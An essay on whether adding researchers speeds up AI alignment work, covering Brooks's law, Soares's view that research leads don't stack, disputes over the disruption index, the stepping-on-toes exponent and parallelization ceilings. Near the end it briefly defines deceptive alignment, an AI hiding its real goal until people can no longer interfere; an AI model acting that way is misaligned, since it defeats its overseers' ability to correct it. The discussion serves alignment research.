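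In the same interview, Christiano guessed that a year's head start in alignment research might shrink to 11 months after five years and to eight months after ten, because other people would rediscover the same things. This fits poorly with Soares's model, in which a year of progress on each of the 25-year pieces is still worth a full year at the end because a larger field can't catch up any faster. Christiano's numbers, like Soares's, were illustrative.

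Some steps in alignment research have to wait for better AI systems. In a second interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano said that much of the past year's work on debate and a related scheme had gone into infrastructure and larger language models, so that the team could begin to see the phenomena it wanted to study. Better models shortened that wait in a way that more theorists would not have. But better models also bring AGI closer. Soares expects only a handful of years, at best, between the first rudimentary AGI and the point where alignment has to work, so he would consider this a poor trade unless the remaining steps were short.

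### Shortening a step without adding people

Yang and colleagues list better tools, hardware and methods as alternatives to hiring, and these can speed up sequential steps as well as divisible ones. If an experiment takes a day instead of a week, a researcher who needs 20 experiments in a row, each designed in response to the last, finishes in four working weeks instead of 20. Spare computing capacity also helps, because nobody has to queue between experiments. Brooks's remedy for a late project was often to trim the task. A research team can do this too, for instance by looking for a method that works on the next generation of models and leaving more powerful models for later.

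These savings shorten the project only if they shorten its longest path. In Soares's model, cutting one of the four long pieces from 25 years to 15 saves no time overall, because the other three still take 25. If all four fall to 15 years, 64 people can finish the project in 15.

Tools will probably help less with conceptual work, where most of the time goes into thinking. But a researcher who spends two days a week on hiring, mentoring and grant applications needs 25 years for a piece of work that would take 15 years full-time. Someone else could take over many of those duties, though mentoring is harder to hand over. Recruiting newcomers to the field can delay the steps that determine when the project finishes if those newcomers need attention from the few people working on the long pieces.

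## Group size and duplicated work in science

In most university laboratories, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) runs several projects at once, each with its own student or postdoctoral researcher. The projects can proceed separately, and a newcomer can start another, so a laboratory should be able to grow further than a software team before hiring stops helping.

In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied how output varies with group size in British biology. They emailed 2,849 principal investigators and analysed the 398 who replied and had spent the previous five years at one university. The investigators' groups had 1 to 31 people, averaged 7.3 including the investigator, and published an average of 22 papers in five years. The slope of papers against group size was 0.57 on logarithmic scales, so a group twice as large published about 1.5 times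 as many papers.

Cook and colleagues found a simpler explanation than coordination problems for a slope below one. A straight line fit the data as well as a curve. It predicted 10.1 papers in five years for an investigator working alone, plus 1.9 for each other member of the group. A group of three would publish 13.9 papers, or 4.6 per person, and a group of 15 would publish 36.7, or 2.4 per person. The average falls by almost half even though the fifteenth person adds as much as the third, because the investigator's large contribution is spread over more people.

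Cook and colleagues found no sign of an optimum size for research groups. Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, had reported that output rose with a laboratory's funding up to about $750,000 a year and then fell. As a result, the agency began giving extra review to grant applications from well-funded laboratories. Cook and colleagues objected that Berg had presented no statistical evidence for the peak, and they thought most earlier reports of an ideal group size had the same weakness.

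Other studies of laboratories have had conflicting results. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, includes 12 studies of research teams that each reached a single overall conclusion. Three found diminishing returns, three increasing returns and three constant returns. Two found that productivity rose and then fell, and one was unclear. Of 13 such studies of whole universities and institutes, nine found increasing returns. Large institutions may gain from sharing expensive equipment, a benefit that a single group can't get by hiring another student.

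The British data don't show what would happen if a particular investigator hired someone. Successful investigators attract money and staff, so some of the 1.9 papers may reflect the investigator's ability. The papers had 9.3 authors on average, more than the average group had members, so many were joint work with other groups. Counting only papers on which the investigator was first or last author gave almost the same slope, 0.56.

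Cook and colleagues concluded that funders would get more papers by supporting more investigators with small groups, unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as an investigator. The straight line gives nearly the same threshold (1.9/10.1, or 0.19). This fits Kidd's view that alignment research needs leads more than contributors. But a student won't produce ten papers just by being named an investigator, and Cook and colleagues warned that hiring more investigators would probably lower their average quality.

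### Disruptive and developmental work

Small groups might also do a different kind of research. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupt them, meaning that later researchers cite the new work instead of the work that came before it.

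The disruption index compares how often later papers cite a study on its own with how often they cite it alongside its references. Suppose 60 later papers cite a study but none of its references, 20 cite the study and at least one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4. It ranges from −1 for purely developmental work to 1 for purely disruptive work.

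The preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) reported that solo authors and five-person teams were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but solo authors were 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained in comparisons of papers by the same scientist that controlled for subject matter. The pattern therefore isn't just a result of different people preferring different team sizes, though a scientist may still choose more collaborators for a different kind of problem.

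The calculation is easy to repeat, and *SciSciNet*, which describes a public database for research on science, reports the same pattern in 48.6 million publications. The dispute is about whether the index measures disruption. If the study in the example had a longer reference list, 300 more papers might cite something on the list without citing the study. The index would fall from 0.4 to 40/400, or 0.1, though the study would be just as original. Larger teams cite more references, so their scores could be lower for that reason alone.

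*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Petersen and colleagues, adjusted for changes in citation practice over time and for larger teams' tendency to have longer reference lists. After these adjustments, disruption rose slightly with team size, but the difference between 2 and 25 authors was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they described as noise. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Wu and two co-authors replied that a five-year citation window was too short because small teams' papers take longer to be recognized. With longer windows, the negative relationship returned.

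*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) used about 47 million papers and reversed the original finding that larger teams are less disruptive. In one test, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until their reference lists were as short as those of solo-authored papers. Disruption then increased with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty.

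However, the deletions could have produced this reversal. If a later paper cites a study together with one of the deleted references, the index now treats that paper as citing the study alone, which raises the study's score. Only papers with more than one author had their scores raised this way. Huang and Xie acknowledged that deleting references raises scores mechanically and presented the test as a diagnostic.

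They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They checked the index against six lists of recognized breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning papers. Depending on the list, a randomly chosen breakthrough outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time on the new index and 26 to 79% of the time on the old one.

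Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* with the example of a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms near absolute zero. The paper reported a condensate in sodium, made soon after another group had produced one in rubidium. The work won a Nobel Prize and clearly built on an earlier success, and the old index gives it −0.55, while the new index gives it +0.61. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, the old index classified 107 as developmental, and the new one gave 106 of these a positive score.

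A paper can score below zero against a reference only if the reference has more than half as many citations as the paper. Most references in a famous paper have far fewer citations than that, so averaging over them raises the paper's score. This ties the new index to citation counts. Prize-winning papers are usually highly cited, and larger teams get somewhat more citations. The new index's success at identifying breakthroughs and its higher scores for large teams could therefore both partly reflect citations rather than disruption.

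Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, which avoids the problem with deletion. Teams were still more likely than solo authors to write papers in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. Lin and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for the most disruptive 5%. The evidence that large teams develop existing ideas is therefore stronger than the evidence that small teams disrupt them, and both claims depend on a contested index.

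In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to support many small, mostly disconnected efforts because most attempts fail. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If they all try the same approach, they may do little better than a single group.

### Duplicated work

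In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, contrasts research with manufacturing. Doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, because people can do the same things twice. But two research teams that do the same work produce hardly more knowledge than one.

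Duplicated work differs from communication overhead in that much of it happens because researchers don't talk to each other. If a field has 100 equally promising questions and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have chosen, n researchers will, on average, work on 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ) different questions.

| Researchers | Questions covered | If the researchers double |
|---|---|---|
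| 10 | 9.6 | 1.90 times as many |
| 100 | 63 | 1.37 times as many |
| 200 | 87 | 1.13 times as many |

In this example, a field of 100 people leaves more than a third of its 100 questions untouched, even though nobody spends time on meetings or training newcomers. They could have covered all 100 if they had agreed on who would do what.

Researchers also don't choose their questions at random. Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, note that economists who study patent races have found that competing firms choose projects that are too similar from society's point of view. Suppose half of the hundred researchers choose among ten fashionable questions and the other half choose among the remaining 90. The field then covers about 48 questions, instead of the 63 it would cover if everyone chose at random among all 100.

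Some repetition is useful because a second group may find a mistake in the first group's work or solve a hard problem that the first group did not. If each group has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, adding a second group nearly doubles the chance of a solution, from 10% to 19%. If each has a 90% chance, the second group increases it by only a tenth, from 90% to 99%. Duplication therefore wastes the most effort on questions that any competent group could answer.

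### The stepping-on-toes exponent

Economists who study long-run growth usually represent the diminishing returns from adding researchers to a field with the stepping-on-toes exponent, λ. If n people work in a field, their effective research effort is n^λ. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the effort when λ is 1, but less than doubles it when λ is lower, because researchers get in each other's way, mainly by duplicating work.

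| λ | Effort with twice the researchers | Effort with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to double the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |

To estimate λ, economists usually assume that the knowledge a field produces in a year is

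δ × n^λ × A^φ,

where A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. The other exponent, φ, is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder to find and positive if they make them easier. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight-line relationship, so a regression can estimate both exponents from data on researchers and discoveries.

*Business and entrepreneurship is declining as scholarly field* applies this method to one academic field from 1961 to 2018 and reports a λ of 0.11 and a φ of −0.23. At that λ, ten times as many researchers would provide only 1.3 times the effective effort. But the study measures new knowledge by adding up papers' disruption scores, so the result depends on the disputed index. A statistical test also found a break in the data, which suggests that one pair of exponents doesn't describe the whole period.

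*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, a method for explaining why studies get different results. The average was around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates were higher when studies measured research effort by labour, included international links, or used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. They were lower in studies that covered only rich countries or measured research resources by population.

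The average of 0.2 is therefore a rough guide at best, and it is probably too low for questions about hiring researchers. It also reflects factors other than duplicated work. For example, if a growing field recruits weaker researchers, effective effort rises more slowly than headcount, and the difference is included in the estimate of λ.

### Crowding or harder ideas

λ is also hard to separate from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace takes 18 times as much research input as it did in 1971.

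If λ is 1, effective effort also rose 18-fold, so each doubling became 18 times harder to achieve. If λ is 0.5, effective effort and difficulty both rose only 4.2-fold, and if λ is 0.2, they rose 1.8-fold. All three values fit the same history. Because the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge grew together, a regression can't easily separate their effects.

The two explanations imply different plans. Suppose a funder can pay 100 researchers for four years or 400 researchers for one. If λ is 0.5 and difficulty doesn't change, the smaller group produces 4 × 10 = 40 units of effective effort and the larger one 20. If λ is 1, both plans produce the same amount, however hard the ideas are. If crowding is the problem, a field should therefore grow slowly unless it has a close deadline, in which case it may have to accept some duplicated work.

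To separate the explanations, economists need cases in which the number of researchers changed sharply while existing knowledge stayed about the same. Instrumental variables can approximate this by using changes in research effort unrelated to how difficult the work is. Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates with this technique, which suggests that simpler regressions underestimate λ.

### Slow uptake of new work in large fields

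Discoveries can also go unnoticed, and Chu and Evans (2021) argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that this becomes more likely as fields grow. Readers who can't keep up with new papers fall back on famous ones, and authors relate their own work to those papers so that reviewers will understand it. New ideas also compete for attention, so none spreads far enough to become well known.

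Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The predicted correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that published 100,000, so the same papers were more likely to stay near the top in larger fields.

Citations in electrical and electronic engineering became more concentrated as the field grew. When output increased from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

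Successful new papers also rose faster in large fields. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached their field's most-cited 0.1%, the predicted median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. In large fields, papers seldom became famous gradually, through readers discovering them and telling others.

Some of the difference in rankings may be statistical. A few extra citations can move a paper a long way up or down the top 50 in a small field, but chance matters less in a large field because the leading papers have so many citations. Chu and Evans also reported that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 13% at 100,000. This finding uses the same index as the work on team size, and reference lists may have lengthened as fields grew, which could lower the score.

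A field's age is another possible explanation. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledged that a new field may try many approaches, settle on a few that work, and grow because of them. In that case, the stable canon would cause the growth instead of resulting from it. They found an effect of size after accounting for time but could not rule this explanation out.

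A field can keep making progress while its most-cited papers stay the same. In molecular biology, a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring protein has been the most cited every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that the field has hardly been stagnant. Their results are still a reason to doubt that doubling the number of papers doubles the number of useful ideas that reach other researchers.

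### A ceiling on parallel research

Even a low λ implies that adding enough researchers could speed up progress without limit. With λ at 0.2, multiplying effective effort by 1,000 takes 10¹⁵ times as many researchers. Nobody could hire that many people, so assuming no limit did little harm when economists applied the assumption to human researchers. It matters more once AI systems can do research, because their numbers could grow very quickly.

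*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that standard growth models treat diminishing returns the same way at every scale, so in these models diminishing returns alone never stop progress. Modellers still use this assumption; *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, raises research labour to a constant power λ.

Trammell argues that this can't be right at the extreme. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

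He therefore adds a second quantity to the usual model, which he calls parallelization technology: whatever lets people or AI systems divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. The scarcer of the two, researchers or this technology, limits effective research input. Suppose a company can run a million AI researchers but knows how to use only 10,000 at once. The other 990,000 add nothing, whereas without this limit, and with λ at 0.5, they would multiply effective effort by ten.

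Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling for a given job, whereas Trammell's ceiling can rise as tools improve. However, only so many people can help with the research needed to raise it. He gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project, as an example of such a tool.

The ceiling affects predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. In the simplest version, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Economists have tried to work out whether this loop would accelerate by comparing past growth in algorithm quality with past growth in research effort. Trammell thinks they also need to know how fast the ceiling rises, and distinguishes three cases:

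- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling doesn't bind and the usual prediction stands.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

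The argument for a ceiling is convincing, but Trammell has no estimate of where it is. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so they may duplicate each other's work more than people would.

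He proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Each group would start from the same state of knowledge, so the experiment could separate the effects of crowding from those of ideas getting harder to find, which isn't possible with historical data.

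*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements work just as well separately, different people could have found them at the same time. If one is useful only once the other is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. This would help show how much of the limit on gains from adding people comes from the problem itself, which better coordination wouldn't change.

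### From established sciences to alignment

Alignment research is small compared with most of the fields in these studies. If each of the roughly 300 researchers in the old estimate wrote three papers a year, the field would produce about 900, close to the 1,000 a year at which Chu and Evans found a lot of turnover among the most-cited work. Their results therefore aren't a good reason to stop recruiting. But alignment papers also compete for attention with the rest of machine learning, which is enormous, and AI tools make it easy to write more alignment papers.

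The findings on team size transfer poorly to alignment research. In their preprint, Wu and colleagues name engineering and computing among the only consistent exceptions to the pattern they found, and their data left out the conferences where much of the research in those fields appears. Alignment researchers publish in similar ways. A funder who prefers small alignment teams should therefore have other reasons, such as lower communication overhead or a wider range of approaches.

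The gain from doubling the number of alignment researchers depends on how many there are for each workable question, and nobody knows how many workable questions alignment has. In the example with 100 questions, the gain from doubling corresponds to a λ of 0.93 for a field of 10 people and 0.18 for a field of 200. An average λ of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that doubling the field would add only 15% to effective effort. A small field can still be crowded if newcomers learn from the same mentors, apply to the same funders and choose the same few topics.

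Economists' estimates also treat discoveries as adding up, so many small ones can make up for a missing large one. Alignment may instead depend on a particular result, such as a reliable way to tell whether a capable system is deceiving its supervisors, and a hundred papers on other questions might not help. In that case, adding people with different approaches could be worthwhile even if most of them achieve nothing. If ten groups each have an independent 2% chance of finding such a result, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 18%.

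Reducing duplication can be much cheaper than hiring. If the hundred researchers in the example published their plans and avoided questions that others had taken, they could cover every question. Without that information, the field would need about 460 people to cover 99 of the questions. A public list of projects would take each group very little time, although companies may not want to reveal their plans. The list would help most with well-specified questions. In conceptual research, two people may describe their projects differently and not realize they are working on the same problem until one of them has solved it.

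## Whether alignment researchers speed up each other's work

Two researchers can avoid duplicating each other's work and still not help each other. Soares argued in 2023 that this is normal in alignment. By contrast, he says highly skilled researchers "stack" if four times as many of them finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

The claim is about people who can lead research, not about engineers or assistants. Soares thinks that anyone who arrives with the vision to do more than incremental work sets off in a new direction. His main example was Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He saw no way that either's research programme helped the other's. In his view, adding the theorist John Wentworth sped up neither of them, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlapped with nobody else's on his list.

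Soares allowed that a lead sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem the same way, and he guessed that partners and good operational support could make a lead about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get leads to pursue one direction together, and none worked, though he said someone else might succeed.

Soares attributed the pattern to the size of the problem. There are a great many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that points towards a plausible one, and most people can't make progress without such an intuition, so the next person who has one will probably try a new approach. Soares didn't think anyone was making a mistake. He thought many sciences began this way, and later generations followed whoever turned out to be right.

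He bases this on his impression of five researchers, most of them theorists, which is weak evidence about people who run experiments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes nearly the opposite problem, in which research "coalesces around a few small clusters" instead of spreading out. Both could be accurate if lead researchers each pursue their own direction and newcomers gather around a few of them.

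### No delay to existing work

Soares's argument differs from Brooks's law, though both say that extra people don't make a project finish sooner. In Brooks's account, newcomers slow the others down, whereas in Soares's, Christiano's research takes just as long whether or not Kosoy enters the field.

The usual remedies for Brooks's law, such as better documentation and fewer meetings, would therefore help little. They save time spent on coordination, and research leads who work on separate paths spend hardly any. These leads would gain more from a like-minded partner or from someone to take over their other duties.

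The argument also differs from Soares's 1,000-person-year model, in which somebody has to complete all four of the long pieces. Here only one path has to succeed. If the time each path takes is unpredictable, it matters a great deal whether the leads are working on rival solutions or on different parts of one solution. Suppose four paths each take 30 years on average, with the kind of random variation described below. The first finishes after 7.5 years on average and the last after 62.5.

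### Paths of unpredictable length

Soares illustrated his worry with a toy model that he called crappy. In it, every lead's approach eventually works, but only after 30 years of study, so the first solution arrives 30 years after the first lead began, no matter how many others join.

The result depends on every path taking exactly the same amount of time. Soares acknowledged that real paths differ in length and that extra people would therefore help at least a little. How much they help depends on how the lengths vary.

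One person who replied to him suggested an exponential distribution, in which a path has the same chance of succeeding each year, however long it has already lasted. If a path takes 30 years on average, that chance is about 3%. With n independent paths, the chance of a success at any moment is n times as high, so the first success comes after 30/n years on average. Twenty leads who never spoke to each other would need 18 months on average, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly.

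Computer scientists use the same calculation for programs that search at random. They run many copies from different starting points and stop when one copy finds an answer. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out what happens when every run also needs some minimum time. If the minimum is x₀ and the random part averages m, the first of n copies finishes after

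x₀ + m/n

on average. With no minimum, the speed-up is proportional to the number of copies. With a minimum, it has a limit. Their predictions closely matched real runs on up to 100 processors and were off by about 20% on up to 256. This supports the formula, but not any particular guess about how long research takes.

The table gives the average number of years until the first success. A single path averages 30 years in every row.

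| How long a path takes | 1 path | 4 paths | 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 years, plus a random time averaging 20 | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| Three steps in a row, each random and averaging 10 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| One random time averaging 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

If the wait can't fall below 10 years however many leads there are, going from one lead to four halves the wait, but adding another sixteen saves only four more years.

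The bottom row is too optimistic for most research because it implies that someone who has worked on an approach for 20 years is no closer to success than someone who began this morning. That may be roughly true of a person who tries one unrelated idea after another. The row with three steps is more realistic for someone whose later results build on earlier ones, since a lead may be lucky with one step but will seldom be lucky with all three.

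So Soares's pessimism depends both on leads not speeding up each other's work and on every path being long, with little chance of an early success. He may be right about the second point, but his observations of who works with whom aren't evidence for it.

The calculation also favours the optimists by treating the paths as independent, when they may all rest on the same mistake. Wentworth's December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most researchers in the field to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. If the solution lies elsewhere, adding researchers who search in the same place will not help find it.

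The programs that Truchet and colleagues studied also stop only when they have a correct answer, but alignment researchers may not know when they have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so researchers have to study proxies. Suppose that false solutions turn up as often as real ones and nobody can tell them apart. Moving from one path to twenty would then bring the first apparent solution much sooner, but that solution would still be as likely to be wrong as right.

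### Other replies to Soares

Several people pointed out that failed approaches are useful to those who come later. A newcomer can read in a few weeks why an idea didn't work instead of spending a year finding out. Soares partly agreed, and suggested that only people who grew up knowing how earlier approaches failed might be able to see one that works.

Learning from an earlier lead's failures can shorten the wait even if every path has a fixed length. If someone starts five years after the first lead but needs 20 years instead of 30, the solution arrives in year 25. However, this only helps later leads learn from earlier ones. Two leads who start on the same day don't benefit from each other's failures until one of them has failed at something.

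Other replies defended spreading out as a first stage. They argued that it makes sense to try many paths while nobody knows which is shortest. Once the best one stands out, people can move to it, and researchers would then begin to stack of their own accord. But they have to agree on which path is best, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

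A less flattering explanation is that the community rewards people for not building on each other's work. Much alignment theory appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where inventing a framework can earn more admiration than extending one. Academic reviewers, by contrast, expect authors to relate their work to earlier research.

Some outside evidence supports this. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing complain that trainees in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

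Funders could address this, for example by asking applicants which researchers' results they plan to use. But publication habits don't explain why Soares failed when he was trying to get people to work together.

Another reply does offer an explanation for Soares's failures. Someone can be very good at mathematics and bad at managing people, and even good managers fail often. On this view, a handful of failures is to be expected, and the solution is to hire a manager. Soares didn't say what he had tried, how often or with whom, so his failures are weak evidence that success is impossible.

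Whether researchers speed up each other's work may also depend on how many of them there are. One person with experience of academic research guessed that, among competent people interested in the same topic, only one pair in 200 to 1,000 think alike and get on well enough to make each other more productive. At that rate, ten researchers would probably include no good match, while the roughly 300 in the old estimate would include between 45 and 224 matching pairs. In Brooks's argument, the growing number of pairs slows down a large team, but here it helps a larger field, provided that the right people meet.

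### What lets engineers divide a job

Engineers on a large project don't all share an intuition about the whole system either, yet their work usually fits together. They can manage without a shared intuition if they have a stated goal, interfaces fixed beforehand and an easy way to test the result.

A stated goal lets everyone agree on what counts as progress. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that people use "alignment" for at least three aims. Some want AI systems to reliably do what their developers ask. Others want to prevent deployed systems from worsening harmful social trends. A third group wants to prevent very capable systems from pursuing goals of their own and taking control.

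These aims can conflict. A method that makes a chatbot invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but someone who worries about takeover might object because it also makes the system more competent. One researcher's work would then set back another's, which is worse than merely not adding to it. Jha and colleagues rely on arguments and examples, not a survey, so they can't say how often this happens. It should be rare within a team whose members joined because they share an aim.

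Fixed interfaces matter because people need to know what their part has to fit. In *So you want to make marginal progress* (2025), Wentworth illustrates this with seven friends who plan a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without online maps. While Alice looks for the main route, one friend plans a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, and another finds a petrol station in Paso Robles. Alice then chooses Interstate 5, which goes nowhere near any of these places, so both friends have wasted their time.

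Two of the others do something useful. One buys snacks, which are welcome on any route. Another notices that only a couple of easy routes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles, and works out how to reach the hotel from each. Wentworth advises choosing problems whose solutions will be useful however someone solves the main one. He thinks a contribution without this property will most likely be worthless, not just small.

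Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that many fields have no single main problem. He gave the example of making AI more capable, where some people improve the training data, others improve the optimisers or the chips, and the gains mostly combine. Wentworth answered that this is possible because somebody has already solved that field's main problem. He expects new paradigms to overturn much of today's alignment work before superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt doubted that this would happen before AI systems replaced human researchers.

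If Greenblatt's description of capabilities research is correct, a company that hires equally for capabilities and alignment work may speed up capabilities more than alignment.

Wentworth accepted that people can work on part of an approach before anyone has chosen it. A researcher who thinks an approach has a 65% chance of being right can reasonably work on a piece of it. The difficulty comes when nobody knows what the possible approaches are.

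A research lead can use someone's work without following the reasoning behind it if there is an easy way to test it. Otherwise, someone has to go through the whole argument, and often only the lead can do that.

Some organisations are trying to create these conditions for alignment. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each part. The team looks for gaps in the sketch and tries to turn them into well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. It then funds experts in those fields who don't yet work on alignment, and expects this to increase parallel progress substantially.

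*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team checks the answers with proofs and experiments. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI asks researchers to turn conceptual challenges into measurable tasks, which would supply the missing test.

The institute created a fund based on this approach, the Alignment Project, which awarded its first grants in February 2026. GovCon Exec reported that the grants went to 60 projects in eight countries and that the fund had grown to more than $36.3 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, saying that no single organisation can make AGI safe and beneficial.

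The grants show that serious funders expect separate groups to be able to help, but it is too early to tell whether 60 sets of results will fit together. That depends partly on whether the sketches correctly describe what a safety case needs. If the team later changes its mind about that, an expert's proof could be correct but address the wrong problem. Africa wrote in March 2026 that his team hadn't yet found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas, so a funder couldn't simply have handed those three out to other groups.

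### An empirical task and a conceptual one

How well alignment research can be divided among researchers depends on the task. Carlsmith's 2025 distinction between empirical and conceptual research, which he bases on how people evaluate the work, is a useful guide. The easiest work to evaluate is what he calls "number go up", where a single measurement shows whether things have improved. In most empirical science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was good and what its result means, but unlike conceptual researchers, they can settle many disagreements with another experiment.

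*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI agents, includes a good example of how people can divide the empirical work of reducing a known fault in a language model. The study covered ten such faults, with benchmarks chosen in advance. To compare the agents with people, it collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on safety for at least a year and written about at least one of the faults.

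All three conditions hold here. The goal is a better score on the benchmark, which is also the test. The interface is simple, since a proposal has to be a method that someone can apply to the model. The 28 researchers didn't need to agree on a theory of alignment, or even meet. A twenty-ninth could have added an idea without taking up the time of anyone but the people running the test.

Even so, the benefits of these ideas don't necessarily add up. If ten people propose ways to reduce the same fault and the team uses one of them, this is another search in which only the best result counts. For the benefits to add up, the methods would have to work together in one model, and a method that corrects one fault might make another worse. Somebody also had to decide that these faults were worth correcting and that the benchmarks measured them properly.

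One conceptual task that Africa mentions is defining deceptive alignment, which is roughly when an AI system hides its real goal until people can no longer interfere. The definition has to be precise enough for someone to write a test and be confident that it detects the right thing.

People who disagree about what makes deception dangerous will want different definitions of it. There are no fixed interfaces between parts of the work, because the definition determines what everyone else has to build. If three people each define a part, their parts will probably rely on different ideas of what a goal is. There is also no easy test of whether the definition is right, because any benchmark should be based on that definition.

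Four people can't each write a quarter of a definition, but they could still write rival definitions and criticize each other's. This might well improve the result, and one of them might find a good definition early.

Work that is easy to test can still be hard to divide. Carlsmith puts general relativity on the empirical side because it made predictions that astronomers could check. It is also one of Soares's main examples of work that needs one person to think for years. Many people could share the work of checking the theory, but the work of developing it was much harder to share. One person who replied to Soares, though, thought that Einstein owed a lot to his collaborators.

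Tasks can also move from one category to the other. Carlsmith observes that people once discussed deceptive alignment and the supervision of very capable systems almost entirely in theory, and that better AI models have made some of these ideas testable. One is debate, Christiano's example of a scheme that several people could work on at once. Experiments let more people take part, but they can also change what the next person should do. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate has gone slowly despite strong teams, partly because of problems that were hard to foresee. In one case, the AI juries that judged the debates turned out to make decisions that were too similar to each other.

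Nobody appears to have directly measured whether alignment researchers speed up each other's work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines on a large scale how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. This is related, but researchers can cite each other often without finishing their work any sooner.

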